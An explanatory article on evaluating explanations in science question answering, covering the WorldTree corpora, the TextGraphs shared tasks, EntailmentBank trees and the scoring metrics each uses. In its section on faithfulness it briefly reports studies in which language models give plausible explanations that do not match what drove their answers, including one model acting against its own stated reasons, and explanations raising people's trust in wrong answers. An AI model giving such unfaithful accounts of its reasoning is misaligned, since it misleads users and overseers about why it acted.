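# Do correct answers come with correct explanations? Measuring explanation quality against answer accuracy in question answering

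## What are the answer and the explanation in explainable question answering?

Explainable question answering is a task in natural language processing in which a system must answer a question and explain why the answer is correct. Much of the research uses school science exams, whose questions are short and plainly worded but often take several pieces of knowledge to answer. Explanations are harder to mark than answers, and a system can get either one right without the other.

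Valentino, Thayaparan and Freitas (2020), in *Case-Based Abductive Natural Language Inference*, gave their system this question: "What force is needed to help stop a child from slipping on ice?" The options were gravity, friction, electric and magnetic. The system chose friction, which is correct, and offered five facts in support:

- Slipping is a kind of motion.
- Ice is a kind of object.
- Friction counters the motion of two objects whose surfaces are touching.
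- To counter something means to reduce, stop or resist it.
- To stop means not to move.

In this field, a fact is one short sentence of knowledge like these. No single fact on the list answers the question. The one about friction comes closest, but it doesn't mention children or ice, and a reader or program can apply it only after working out that slipping is motion and ice is an object. A question that requires combining two or more facts is called a multi-hop question, where a hop is the step from one fact to another.

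### Turning a question into a hypothesis

Facts can support a statement but not a question, so many systems begin by joining the question and one of its options into a declarative sentence, called the hypothesis. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, built a program for this step. From "Who called Taylor?" and the answer "Liz", it produces "Liz called Taylor". A version that followed hand-written grammar rules wrote that Madonna was born "in August 16, 1958", while a trained neural network correctly used "on". The network's output exactly matched a human-written sentence only about half the time, though a sentence that differs from the human one may still be good.

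A question with four options gives four hypotheses, of which three are normally false. For the child on the ice, one hypothesis is that friction is the force needed, and another is that gravity is. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) uses terms from philosophy, calling the hypothesis the *explanandum* (the thing to explain) and the facts the *explanans* (the things that explain it).

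The system of Valentino and colleagues builds an explanation for every hypothesis, including the false ones. A fact scores well if its wording resembles the hypothesis, if human-written explanations of similar questions contain it, and if chains of shared concepts connect it to the hypothesis. The system adds up the scores of the chosen facts and picks the option with the highest total as the answer. *ExplanationLP* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) works on the same principle, using an optimisation program to pick the best-connected set of facts for each option. Both systems use abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation. Although they derive the answer from the explanation, either can be correct without the other.

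In explanation reconstruction, the system receives a question with its correct answer and only has to select the facts that explain the answer from a large collection. A system can therefore do well at this task without being able to answer exam questions. *TextGraphs 2020 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Jansen and Ustalov, 2020) describes a public competition on the task, under the name explanation regeneration.

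### The WorldTree corpora

Work of this kind needs a collection of facts and human explanations to compare the machine's with. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) provides both. Jansen and colleagues started from 2,201 multiple-choice questions for American pupils in third to fifth grade and excluded those that did not suit their format, such as questions that require spatial or mathematical knowledge. About 1,680 questions remained. For each, a trained annotator put together one explanation of the correct answer, and a second annotator reviewed it. The reviewed explanation is the reference explanation, often called the gold explanation.

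The first version holds 4,950 facts in 62 tables. Each table covers one kind of relation, such as what kind of thing something is, what it is part of, or what it causes. Each fact is a table row, with filler words added so that it also reads as an English sentence. Explanations average 6.3 facts, and the annotators reused rows wherever they could. For example, "An animal is a kind of organism" appears in 89 explanations.

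Xie, Thiem and colleagues (2020), in *WorldTree V2*, extended the corpus to middle school, up to ninth grade. They report 5,114 questions and 9,216 facts in 66 tables. The version Jansen and Ustalov gave to the competitors has about 4,400 questions, and later researchers tend to quote the smaller figure. An explanation contains about six facts on average and at most 16.

That is long by the standards of the field. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) compared several collections in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* and put the average at 5.6 facts for the second WorldTree, compared with 2.4 for HotpotQA, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 2.0 for eQASC, a set of science questions.

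The explanations are long partly because of the reader they are written for. One WorldTree question asks which characteristic would best help a tree survive a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A science teacher only needs to be told that bark is a protective covering. A pupil may also need to be told that thicker things resist damage better, and a small child may need to be told that fire harms trees and that a tree is a living thing. The annotators aimed somewhere below the level of a five-year-old, close to first principles, and their explanation of this answer has 13 facts in the second version.

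#### What each fact is for

The annotators gave every fact in an explanation a role:

- **Central** facts state the scientific principle that the question tests. For the child on the ice, this is the fact that friction counters motion.
- **Grounding** facts link the question's particular terms to the general terms of a central fact, as "ice is a kind of object" does.
- **Lexical-glue** facts connect two ways of wording the same thing, as "to stop means not to move" does.

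The first version had a fourth role, background, for extra information that the inference didn't need. The second version dropped this role. Its explanations have an average of 2.4 central facts, 1.6 grounding facts and 1.3 lexical-glue facts.

A program needs grounding facts even when they look trivial to a person. Thayaparan and colleagues use the example of two sticks that get warm when someone rubs them together. The solver has to connect "stick" to "object" and "rubbing together" to "moving against" before it can use a general fact about friction.

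WorldTree explanations need lexical glue because every fact in an explanation must share at least one meaningful word with the question, the answer or another fact in the same explanation. These shared words link the facts into a graph that a program can trace from question to answer. In one question about freezing water, for example, the correct answer is that the molecules "decrease in speed", but the word in the central fact is "slower". The annotators therefore had to add the fact that to slow down means to decrease speed.

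According to *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021), the facts in an explanation had to form a logically coherent whole as well as share words. A program that only follows shared words does not check for this coherence. Jansen and Ustalov describe a search that starts with apples in an orchard and ends up at Apple computers. An explanation is spurious when its facts do not support the answer, even if they share many words with it.

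### Four combinations of right and wrong

An answer and its explanation can each be right or wrong, and Valentino and colleagues give examples of all four combinations from their own system. They count an explanation as accurate if the central fact the system chose also appears in the WorldTree reference explanation.

| Answer | Explanation | What the question asks | System's answer | Main fact offered |
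|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Which force helps stop a child slipping on ice | Friction | Friction counters the motion of touching objects |
| Right | Wrong | Which activity suffers most in a drought year | Farming | Farming changes the environment |
| Wrong | Right | Which information best helps to identify a rock | Its size (correct: its minerals) | A thing's properties help to identify it |
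| Wrong | Wrong | Which force made a ball roll down a hill | Friction (correct: gravity) | Friction counters the motion of touching objects |

The system's answer to the drought question would get full marks on its own, but its explanation reverses cause and effect. The explanation is that a drought is a slow environmental change and that farming changes the environment. Both statements are reasonable, but the question is about how drought affects farming, and the explanation leaves out that crops need water.

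In the rock question, the system found the principle being tested but applied it to the wrong option. Size is a property, and properties help to identify things, but a rock's minerals are also a property and are far more useful for identifying it. The explanation is accurate by the study's standard, but it gives no reason to prefer size over minerals.

The ball on the hill is the most instructive of the four examples because its main fact is the same one that explained the child on the ice. The fact is still true on the hill, but there it counts against the answer because friction would slow the ball down. A list of true facts can therefore be a bad explanation, so a judge has to consider the facts together with the hypothesis they are meant to support. Whether an explanation is judged wrong also depends on what the annotators wrote, since they gave only one explanation per question where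 several might have been sound.

### Relevance, completeness and faithfulness

Calling an explanation correct can mean that its facts are true and relevant, that they are enough to support the answer, or that the system actually used them.

Relevance is a property of each individual fact. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) had experienced science teachers rate how relevant facts were to WorldTree questions. One question asks what the pollution from burning fossil fuels contributes to, and the answer is acid rain. The teachers gave "Emitting sulfur dioxide causes acid rain" the highest rating. They rated "The air contains carbon dioxide" irrelevant, although it is also true.

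Completeness is a property of the whole set of facts: a set is complete if its facts together lead from the question to the answer without a gap. Removing "slipping is a kind of motion" from the first example leaves a gap, even though the other four facts are as relevant as before. How much a gap matters depends on the reader, as the thick bark example shows. A teacher would fill in the missing fact without noticing. Calling an explanation complete therefore means little without specifying the reader.

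Facts can also be enough to establish a conclusion and still be false. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, give a nice example: a rabbit has six legs, because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The conclusion follows perfectly well, and the trouble is entirely in the second premise. Their system, Entailer, keeps the two kinds of error apart. It generates premises p₁, p₂ and so on for a hypothesis H, scores each premise for truth, scores the step from the premises to H for validity, and multiplies:

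score of the proof = truth(p₁) × truth(p₂) × … × validity(premises → H)

Every score lies between 0 and 1, so a single premise or inference that scores near zero gives the whole proof a low score. However, the truth scores come from the language model itself. If the model gives a high truth score to the claim that animals have six legs, the false premise in the rabbit example goes undetected.

The word links in a WorldTree explanation show which facts belong together, but the corpus does not record which of them combine to give which conclusion. To record this, Dalvi and colleagues rebuilt explanations for 1,840 science questions as trees. Each step joins two or more statements into an intermediate conclusion, until the last step yields the hypothesis. A missing fact is much easier to spot in such a tree, because some conclusion no longer follows from the statements under it.

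An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the system's answer, whether or not it is scientifically correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights words in the input as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would not show how the system reached its answer. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it sounds right.

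Faithfulness is independent of relevance and completeness. When Valentino and colleagues' system chose friction for the ball on the hill, its explanation was scientifically poor, but the scores of its facts determined the choice, so it accurately reported the facts behind the answer. It did not show how the system used those facts, because the system added up scores for similarity and shared concepts, which is not how a reader would get from those sentences to a conclusion. Conversely, a language model might pick an option because of a wording pattern in exam questions and then write a correct textbook account of friction, which would be relevant and complete but unfaithful.

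The terms used here can be misleading. Tafjord and colleagues call a chain of reasoning "faithful" if the answer follows from it, which is closer to completeness, and "truthful" if it reflects what the model itself believes.

Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to check. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. One proxy is whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do when the question changes slightly. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the observers were other language models, and explanations from the best-performing models corrected roughly a third of the observers' wrong predictions. One explanation in the same study was badly misleading, because the model acted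 against the reasons it had just given when the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians in a driving dilemma.

An evaluator who measures only answer accuracy gives the drought answer and the friction answer the same score. Users, by contrast, often see the explanation but can't check the answer. In the experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people accept more of an AI's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on inaccurate predictions as much as on accurate ones, and sometimes more.

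## How is a reconstructed explanation scored?

Every WorldTree question comes with a reference explanation, so a program can score a system's explanation by comparing it with the reference. The comparison depends on whether the system returns a set of facts, a ranking of every fact in the collection, or a tree that shows how the facts combine.

### Comparing two sets of facts

Suppose annotators chose six facts as the reference explanation for an answer, and a system returns five facts, three of which are in the reference. Precision is the share of returned facts that are in the reference, here 3/5. Recall is the share of reference facts that the system returned, here 3/6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that falls closer to the lower number, and here it is about 0.55.

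precision = 3 / 5 = 0.60

recall = 3 / 6 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50) = 0.55

F1 stays low if a system gets high precision by returning too few facts or high recall by returning too many. If it returns just one fact and that fact is correct, its precision is perfect but its F1 is 0.29. If it returns all 4,950 facts in the first WorldTree, its recall is perfect but its F1 is about 0.002.

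Precision stands in for relevance here, and recall for completeness, but only as far as the reference goes. A relevant fact that the annotators happened to leave out lowers precision just as much as an irrelevant one does. Recall has a different weakness, which is that every reference fact counts the same. Jansen and Ustalov (2019), in *TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*, discuss a question about why recycling newspapers is good for the environment. The answer is that it helps conserve resources, and the reference explanation has five facts, which in slightly shortened form are:

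- Recycling resources helps the environment and conserves those resources.
- A newspaper is made of paper.
- Trees are a source of paper.
- Trees are a kind of resource.
- To be good for something means to have a positive impact on it.

A system that finds every fact except the last has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89, and few adult readers would notice the gap. A system that misses only "trees are a source of paper" gets the same scores, but its explanation doesn't connect newspapers to trees, so the reader never learns which resource would be saved by recycling newspapers.

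### Scoring a ranked list

A system that returns a set of facts has to decide how many to include. The TextGraphs competitions, the source of most published scores for explanation reconstruction, removed that decision by having systems rank the whole collection of facts. A good system puts the reference facts at the top.

The simplest measure for a ranking is precision at k, the share of the top k facts that belong to the reference. Average precision takes in the whole ranking. The scorer finds the place of each reference fact in the list, works out the precision at that place, and averages these values over all the reference facts. Suppose the five facts in the first example came in a ranked list, with the three correct ones in places 1, 3 and 4. The precisions at those places are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. The other three reference facts never appear, so each adds zero:

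average precision = (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.40

If the same three facts were ranked third, fourth and fifth, average precision would drop to 0.24, but precision, recall and F1 for the set would not change. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all questions.

Average precision depends heavily on the top of the list. In one of Jansen and Ustalov's examples, a student leaves an ice cube on a plate in the sun and finds only water ten minutes later, and the question asks which process caused the change. The answer is melting, and the reference has 11 facts. A simple program that matches words ranked the collection for this question. Its top 20 included the melting point of iron and the piles of rock that melting glaciers leave behind. The reference facts came in places 1, 7, 18, 53 and 102, followed by six much lower places, the last of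 them 3,956. The sum is:

average precision = (1/1 + 2/7 + 3/18 + 4/53 + 5/102 + …) / 11 = 1.63 / 11 = 0.149

The top-ranked fact, "melting is a kind of process", contributes 1.00 of the 1.63 but hardly helps a pupil understand why the ice turned to water. The definition of melting, ranked 18th, contributes 0.17. The six lowest-ranked facts together contribute less than 0.06, and moving the last one up from place 3,956 to place 500 would raise the score by less than 0.002. A system can therefore rank a necessary fact far down the list with very little effect on its score.

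Average precision also ignores the relative order of the reference facts, so swapping two of them in the ranking doesn't change the score. However, *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* describes the task's goal as putting the relevant facts first and in a logical order.

### The TextGraphs shared tasks

In a shared task, research teams compete by building systems for the same problem, and the organisers score them on the same hidden test questions. TextGraphs, a workshop on graph-based methods for language processing, ran a shared task on explanation regeneration in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

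For the 2019 competition, Jansen and Ustalov provided 902 questions for training, 214 for development and 541 for testing. The baseline was a standard retrieval method called tf.idf, which gives rare words more weight than common ones. It compared the words of each fact with those of the question and the answer, and reached a MAP of 0.296. All four teams that entered beat this baseline. The winner, ChainsOfReasoning, reached 0.563, and the other three scored between 0.394 and 0.413.

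The winning team used BERT, a language model from Google, to score every fact in the collection. They also found that for 76% of questions, the rest of the explanation was within one hop of the top 25 facts that tf.idf retrieved. So they trained a second BERT model to score short chains starting from those facts. On its own, the chain model did slightly worse than the first model. The best result came from using the chain model where it was confident and the first model elsewhere.

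Jansen and Ustalov then broke the scores down, which shows how much a single MAP score leaves out. ASU and JS are their abbreviations for two of the teams. The overall scores in this table differ slightly from the official ones, mostly because the organisers left out a few faulty references. The Red Dragon AI figures reflect improvements the team made after the deadline.

| System | MAP | Precision at 1 | Precision at 20 | MAP, central facts | MAP, lexical glue | MAP, facts sharing no content word with question or answer |
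|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (tf.idf) | 0.30 | 55% | 11% | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| JS | 0.40 | 67% | 13% | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| ASU | 0.42 | 63% | 18% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Red Dragon AI | 0.48 | 79% | 18% | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ChainsOfReasoning | 0.57 | 79% | 21% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Red Dragon AI and ChainsOfReasoning have the same precision at 1, although their MAPs differ considerably. Precision at 1 doesn't measure completeness, because the top fact is only about a sixth of an average explanation. The 79% is the share of questions for which the system's top-ranked fact belonged to the correct explanation, not the share that it explained correctly.

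Precision at 20, by contrast, can make a ranking look worse than it is. Explanations average about six facts, so even a perfect ranking would score only about 31%. The winner's score of 21% means that its top 20 contained about four reference facts per question.

The comparison of JS with ASU matters more to anyone who wants to use such a system. ASU has the higher MAP, but JS is clearly better at finding central facts, which state the scientific principle. ASU's advantage comes from lexical glue, which Jansen and Ustalov say most human readers would regard as excess detail. A pupil might well prefer JS's explanations despite its lower MAP.

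The last column is the hardest test of multi-hop inference because a system can't find these facts by matching words with the question or answer and has to reach them through other facts. The baseline fails completely. The winner scores 0.31, compared with 0.68 on facts that share two or more content words with the question or answer. A system with a higher overall score doesn't always do better here. Red Dragon AI beats ASU overall but scores lower in this column.

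All of these scores treat the reference as the only correct explanation. The organisers re-rated top-ranked facts by hand for 14 questions and found that 12% to 27% of those facts were highly relevant but missing from the reference.

#### The 2020 and 2021 competitions

In 2020 Jansen and Ustalov set the same task on the second version of WorldTree, which has more than twice as many training questions. The tf.idf baseline's MAP fell from 0.30 to 0.23, so the questions had become harder for word matching, and MAP scores from the two years can't be compared directly. Language models took the top places in both years. The call for participation in the next competition, *The Third Shared Task on Explanation Regeneration at TextGraphs-15*, still described absolute performance as modest.

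Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues (2021) explain in *TextGraphs 2021 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* that the earlier competitions aimed at completeness, whereas theirs concentrated on relevance. They used about 250,000 human ratings of how relevant a fact was to a question. Average precision can't use such ratings because it only distinguishes facts inside the reference from facts outside it.

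They chose normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In the common form of this measure, the scorer divides the rating of the fact in place i by log₂(i + 1), so that lower-ranked facts count for less. The sum of the results is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). The scorer then divides this by the DCG of the best possible order, so that a perfect ranking scores 1.

Take three facts with ratings of 3, 2 and 0. Suppose a system puts the fact rated 2 first, the irrelevant one second and the best one last:

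DCG of the system's order = 2/1 + 0/1.58 + 3/2 = 3.50

DCG of the best order = 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26

NDCG = 3.50 / 4.26 = 0.82

The best system in the 2021 competition also scored 0.82, which Thayaparan and colleagues describe as 32% above baseline methods. DeepBlueAI is first on the public leaderboard, CodaLab's *Multi-Hop Inference Explanation Regeneration (TextGraphs-15)* (2021), with 0.8190. The small example shows that a ranking can get this score with visible mistakes near the top, although the competitors had to rank thousands of facts instead of three, which is much harder. The rise from 0.56 in 2019 to 0.82 in 2021 does not measure progress, because the scoring formula, the questions and the standard for a good fact all changed.

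One participant questioned the new scoring in *Evaluation Criteria*, a thread on the competition's forum. The participant welcomed the reward for finding the harder facts that link question and answer, but complained that the scoring now did little to encourage working out the core logic of an explanation, since systems earned credit for any statement the experts liked.

The newspaper example supports this complaint. Suppose the raters gave its five facts equal ratings and everything else zero. A system that ranked four of them at the top and "trees are a source of paper" 20th would still have an NDCG of 0.95. The organisers chose to study relevance alone, so this limits what the 0.82 means more than it reveals a flaw in the competition.

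#### The systems already had the correct answer

The organisers supplied the correct answer in all three years. This is a sensible way to study explanation by itself, because a wrong guess can't affect the score. But the competitions cannot show whether good explanations go with correct answers, because there are no wrong answers to compare with.

Jansen and Ustalov mention that a language model of the time had answered 90% of elementary science questions correctly. That figure is not comparable to the best MAP of 0.56, because the two numbers come from different systems with different tasks, and a MAP of 0.56 does not mean that 56% of the explanations were right.

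### Scoring explanation trees

A set or ranking of facts doesn't show how the facts combine, and a system can combine the right facts incorrectly. Dalvi and colleagues examined one question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room. The answer is no. Their system picked all the right facts, but it combined the fact that one person is in the dark room with the fact that another is looking into it, and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside. The explanation got a perfect score for its choice of facts even though it contradicted the answer it was meant to support.

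Dalvi and colleagues call their collection of trees EntailmentBank. An average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, and the facts at the bottom, where the explanation starts, are its leaves. They set three tasks, and in each the system receives the correct hypothesis and has to build the tree:

- In Task 1 it also receives exactly the leaves of the reference tree.
- In Task 2 it receives those leaves mixed with 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences.
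- In Task 3 it has to find the leaves itself in the full WorldTree collection, with some added facts.

Before scoring a tree, a program has to work out which of its intermediate conclusions corresponds to which conclusion in the reference. The wording may differ, so the program compares the leaves underneath. For each pair of conclusions it divides the number of leaves they share by the number of different leaves under either of them, and it matches each conclusion with the reference conclusion that gives the highest ratio. It then gives four scores:

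- **Leaves:** F1 between the system's leaves and the reference leaves.
- **Steps:** F1 over the individual steps, where a step is correct only if it combines exactly the same statements as the matching reference step.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** F1 over the new sentences the system wrote. A sentence is correct if BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning, gives it more than 0.28. Dalvi and colleagues set this threshold using 300 pairs that they had labelled by hand.
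- **Whole tree:** 1 if everything above is correct, and otherwise 0.

The original system was the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model. The highest recent scores are from *Natural Logic at the Core* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which trained the smaller T5-large by reinforcement learning, rewarding steps that a logic checker accepted. The table gives both systems' test results as percentages.

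| Task | System | Leaves (F1) | Steps (F1) | Intermediate conclusions (F1) | Whole tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dalvi and colleagues | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| 1 | Shi and colleagues | 100.0 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 42.6 |
| 2 | Dalvi and colleagues | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| 2 | Shi and colleagues | 83.6 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| 3 | Dalvi and colleagues | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |
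| 3 | Shi and colleagues | 48.1 | 17.5 | 47.8 | 13.2 |

In Task 1, the original system had practically all the right leaves but got only about half of the steps right. A score based only on the choice of facts would not have shown the errors in the steps.

The whole-tree score is also limited because it combines results for very easy and very hard trees. In Task 2, the original system got 79% of the one-step trees completely right, 18% of the two-step trees, and none of the trees with five or more steps. Of its 87 perfect trees, 69 had a single step. The overall 25.6% is therefore a weak measure of how well the system could build a long explanation.

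#### Valid trees that score zero

The tree scores are also too low. If the reference combines three facts in a single step, and a system combines two of them first and then adds the third, the system's reasoning may be just as good, but it gets 100% for its leaves and 0% for its steps. Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 of the Task 1 trees by hand and judged 58% of them fully correct, compared with an automatic score of about 36%.

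That 22-point gap is three times as large as the improvement on Task 1 between 2021 and 2025. Shi and colleagues' system may reason better than the original, or it may be better at laying out trees the way the annotators did, and the automatic score can't show which.

In Task 3, a system can build a valid tree that differs from the reference and get no credit for it. To make this less likely, Dalvi and colleagues removed sentences that closely resembled the reference leaves before testing. Their retrieval program found only 66% of the needed leaves on average. Some trees also need a fact about the situation in the question, such as a ball rolling down a hill. The collection does not contain these facts, and the original system had no way to supply them.

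General-purpose language models do not always do better on these measures than models trained for the task. *SEER* (2024) introduced another system built on T5-large and compared it with GPT-4 on Task 3. With three prompting methods, GPT-4 got between 10.5% and 11.0% of the trees completely right, while the much smaller trained model got 12.9%. That version of GPT-4 dates from late 2023, so the result is a poor guide to what current models would score. But *From Sentences to Proof Trees* (Gupta, 2026) also found that a language model fine-tuned to write proofs beat every prompting strategy tested on EntailmentBank. Training on reference trees may help partly because it teaches a model how the annotators liked to divide up their steps.

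One way to avoid the problem is to score trees without a reference. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) describes a tree integrity score, for which GPT-4 judges whether the conclusion of each step follows from its premises. A valid tree can then get full marks even if its layout is unusual. However, the score is only as reliable as GPT-4's judgement, and readers can't check it against a human-written reference.

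#### Answer scores reported alongside tree scores

EntailmentBank's three tasks have the same main limitation as the TextGraphs competitions: they give the system the correct answer from the start. A variant called EntailmentBankQA removes this limitation by making the system build its reasoning before it chooses among the answer options. *SEER* reports 92.7% correct answers in the Task 1 version of this test and 85.6% in the Task 2 version. When given the answer, the same method got 40.6% and 34.7% of trees entirely right.

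The contrast is even larger on STREET, a benchmark that requires both an answer and a graph of the reasoning behind it. On its grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 gave the correct answer 94% of the time, but its graph matched the reference only 10% of the time. As with the whole-tree score, any deviation from the reference graph counts as a failure, so an unknown share of the other 90% may be sound reasoning in a different layout. The two percentages are also separate averages over all the problems, so they don't show whether GPT-4 correctly answered the problems where its graph matched. Showing that would require scoring the answer and explanation to each question together.

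## How reliable are the reference explanations?

Scores for sets, rankings and trees mostly depend on a human-written reference explanation, which can mislead in two ways. Annotators usually write only one explanation per question, so a system that finds a different but equally good one gets a low score. The reference may also have a gap or a logical mistake, and a system that reproduces the reference gets full marks for a faulty argument.

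### Good explanations that the annotators did not write

One WorldTree question asks what will most likely happen when people clear trees from the land. The answer is soil erosion. In slightly shortened form, the reference explanation is:

- Trees are plants.
- Plants have roots.
- Plant roots inhibit soil erosion.
- Removing an inhibitor makes a process happen.

A system offered five other facts:

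- Soil erosion is the movement of soil by wind or water.
- Tree roots reduce soil erosion.
- More deforestation means more soil erosion.
- A deforested area is one where people have cut down the trees.
- To clear a forest means to cut down its trees.

The system's explanation is arguably better than the reference explanation, since it includes a definition of soil erosion. But the two lists share no facts, so the system's precision, recall and F1 are all zero.

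Jansen and colleagues, whose teachers rated the acid rain facts, set out to measure how much good work such scores miss. Rating every fact for every question in the second WorldTree would have taken about 40 million ratings, so they drew up a shortlist for each question. They trained two language models, BERT and its variant RoBERTa, on the reference explanations, took each model's top 20 facts, and added any reference facts that both models had missed. The shortlists average 29 facts and come to about 126,000 in total. Three teachers with 8 to 20 years of experience in science teaching spent several months rating them on a four-point scale:

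- **3, core:** the fact directly addresses the topic that the question tests.
- **2, important:** the fact supports a core fact or links it to the question's examples.
- **1, extra detail:** the fact adds something, but leaving it out creates no important gap.
- **0, irrelevant:** the fact has no bearing on the question.

Two teachers rated most of the facts independently and gave the same rating 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.46, usually considered moderate. In 88% of the disagreements, the ratings differed by only one point. The teachers attributed the disagreements to taste, as some preferred fuller explanations than others.

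| Teachers' rating | Facts in the reference | Facts not in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 8,579 | 7,245 |
| Important | 9,063 | 36,399 |
| Extra detail | 2,846 | 36,962 |
| Irrelevant | 315 | 24,795 |

The teachers considered 98.5% of the reference facts relevant, but they also found 80,600 relevant facts missing from the references. That is about 18 per question, and four times as many facts as the references contain.

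That total overstates the gaps in the references. Nearly half of the missing facts are only extra detail. The researchers also averaged the two ratings and rounded up, so a fact counts as relevant even if one teacher gave it a 1 and the other a 0. A missing fact may also be an alternative to one already in the reference. The reference for the acid rain question includes the fact that emitting sulfur dioxide causes acid rain, and one of the missing facts is that gases from burning oil and coal cause acid rain when they dissolve in water in the atmosphere. A good explanation could use either. But even on the strictest count, 7,245 core facts are missing, between one and two per question, and a system loses precision for each one it finds.

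#### Changing the standard changes the ranking

Jansen and colleagues then scored three ranking systems against the original references and against the teachers' ratings. Two were the BERT and RoBERTa models that had produced the shortlists. The third, TFR-BERT, reordered BERT's top 100 facts. The table shows each system's mean average precision (MAP) under three definitions of a correct fact.

| System | In the reference | Extra detail or higher | Important or higher |
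|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

TFR-BERT is clearly the worst system when judged by the original references, with a MAP of 0.49. If facts that the teachers rated important or core count as correct, its MAP rises to 0.63 and it becomes the best, while RoBERTa gains only 0.04. Someone choosing between these systems using the original references would therefore have rejected the one whose top facts the teachers valued most.

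However, TFR-BERT is last again if extra detail also counts as correct, so its lead depends on what the marker accepts. It was also the only one of the three trained on the teachers' ratings, while the other two were trained on the references. Part of its lead may therefore come from fitting these particular teachers' preferences. The comparison is stronger evidence that the choice of standard can reverse a ranking than that TFR-BERT gives the best explanations.

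#### Checking whole explanations by hand

Ratings of single facts can't show whether a set of facts is complete, so Jansen and colleagues checked by hand the explanations that three systems gave for 50 questions. Each system's explanations averaged about eight facts. T5-UnifiedQA writes its own facts, and a program then matches them to the nearest WorldTree facts. TFR-BERT returns the eight facts it ranks highest. The schema system fills in templates for facts that belong together, such as those about a change of state.

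The automatic score for relevance is the share of an explanation's facts that the teachers rated 1 or higher. In automatic scoring, an explanation counts as complete if it contains every reference fact that the teachers rated important or core. In the manual check, it counts as complete if an expert can follow it from question to answer without a significant gap.

| System | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, manual | Complete, automatic | Complete, manual |
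|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-UnifiedQA | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Schema | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

TFR-BERT's completeness doubles from 0.36 to 0.72 when explanations are scored by hand instead of automatically. The schema system scores twice as high as T5-UnifiedQA on the automatic measure of completeness, but the two are equal when scored by hand. The error in the automatic measure therefore varies between systems, so a researcher can't correct it by adding a constant to every score.

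One of the schema system's explanations shows how this happens. The question is which object generates waves that can travel through a vacuum, and the answer is a light bulb. The reference explanation has four facts, all important or core: a light bulb generates visible light, visible light is a kind of light, light is a kind of wave, and light can travel through a vacuum. The system found the first and third. Instead of the other two, it gave the facts that electromagnetic waves can travel through a vacuum and that light travels fastest through one. This explanation is incomplete by the automatic measure, but the human judge accepted it.

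The sample is small. A score of 0.72 means 36 of 50 explanations, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Even at the bottom of that range, the true figure for TFR-BERT would be well above 0.36. One of the researchers judged completeness, which might have favoured the systems, but one of the teachers agreed with 89% of the judgements.

The paper also combines relevance and completeness into a version of F1, and the printed formula has a mistake:

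printed: F1 = relevance × completeness / (relevance + completeness)

correct: F1 = 2 × relevance × completeness / (relevance + completeness)

In the larger automatic evaluation, TFR-BERT has a relevance of 0.74 and a completeness of 0.59. The printed formula combines these into a score of 0.33, but the results table lists 0.66, so the researchers evidently used the factor of 2 that the printed formula omits. Similarly, Jansen and colleagues define completeness in words as the share of reference facts that the system found, but the formula in the appendix divides by the number of facts in the system's explanation, which would make it a kind of precision.

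#### The same problem in newer benchmarks

References with missing alternatives are still common. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined two benchmarks in which a system answers questions about long documents and has to find or cite the evidence. One question asks for the largest percentage reported for voters who thought an election was dirtier than earlier ones. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and twice on page 34. The reference points only to the chart, so a system that finds the figure on page 34 gets no credit.

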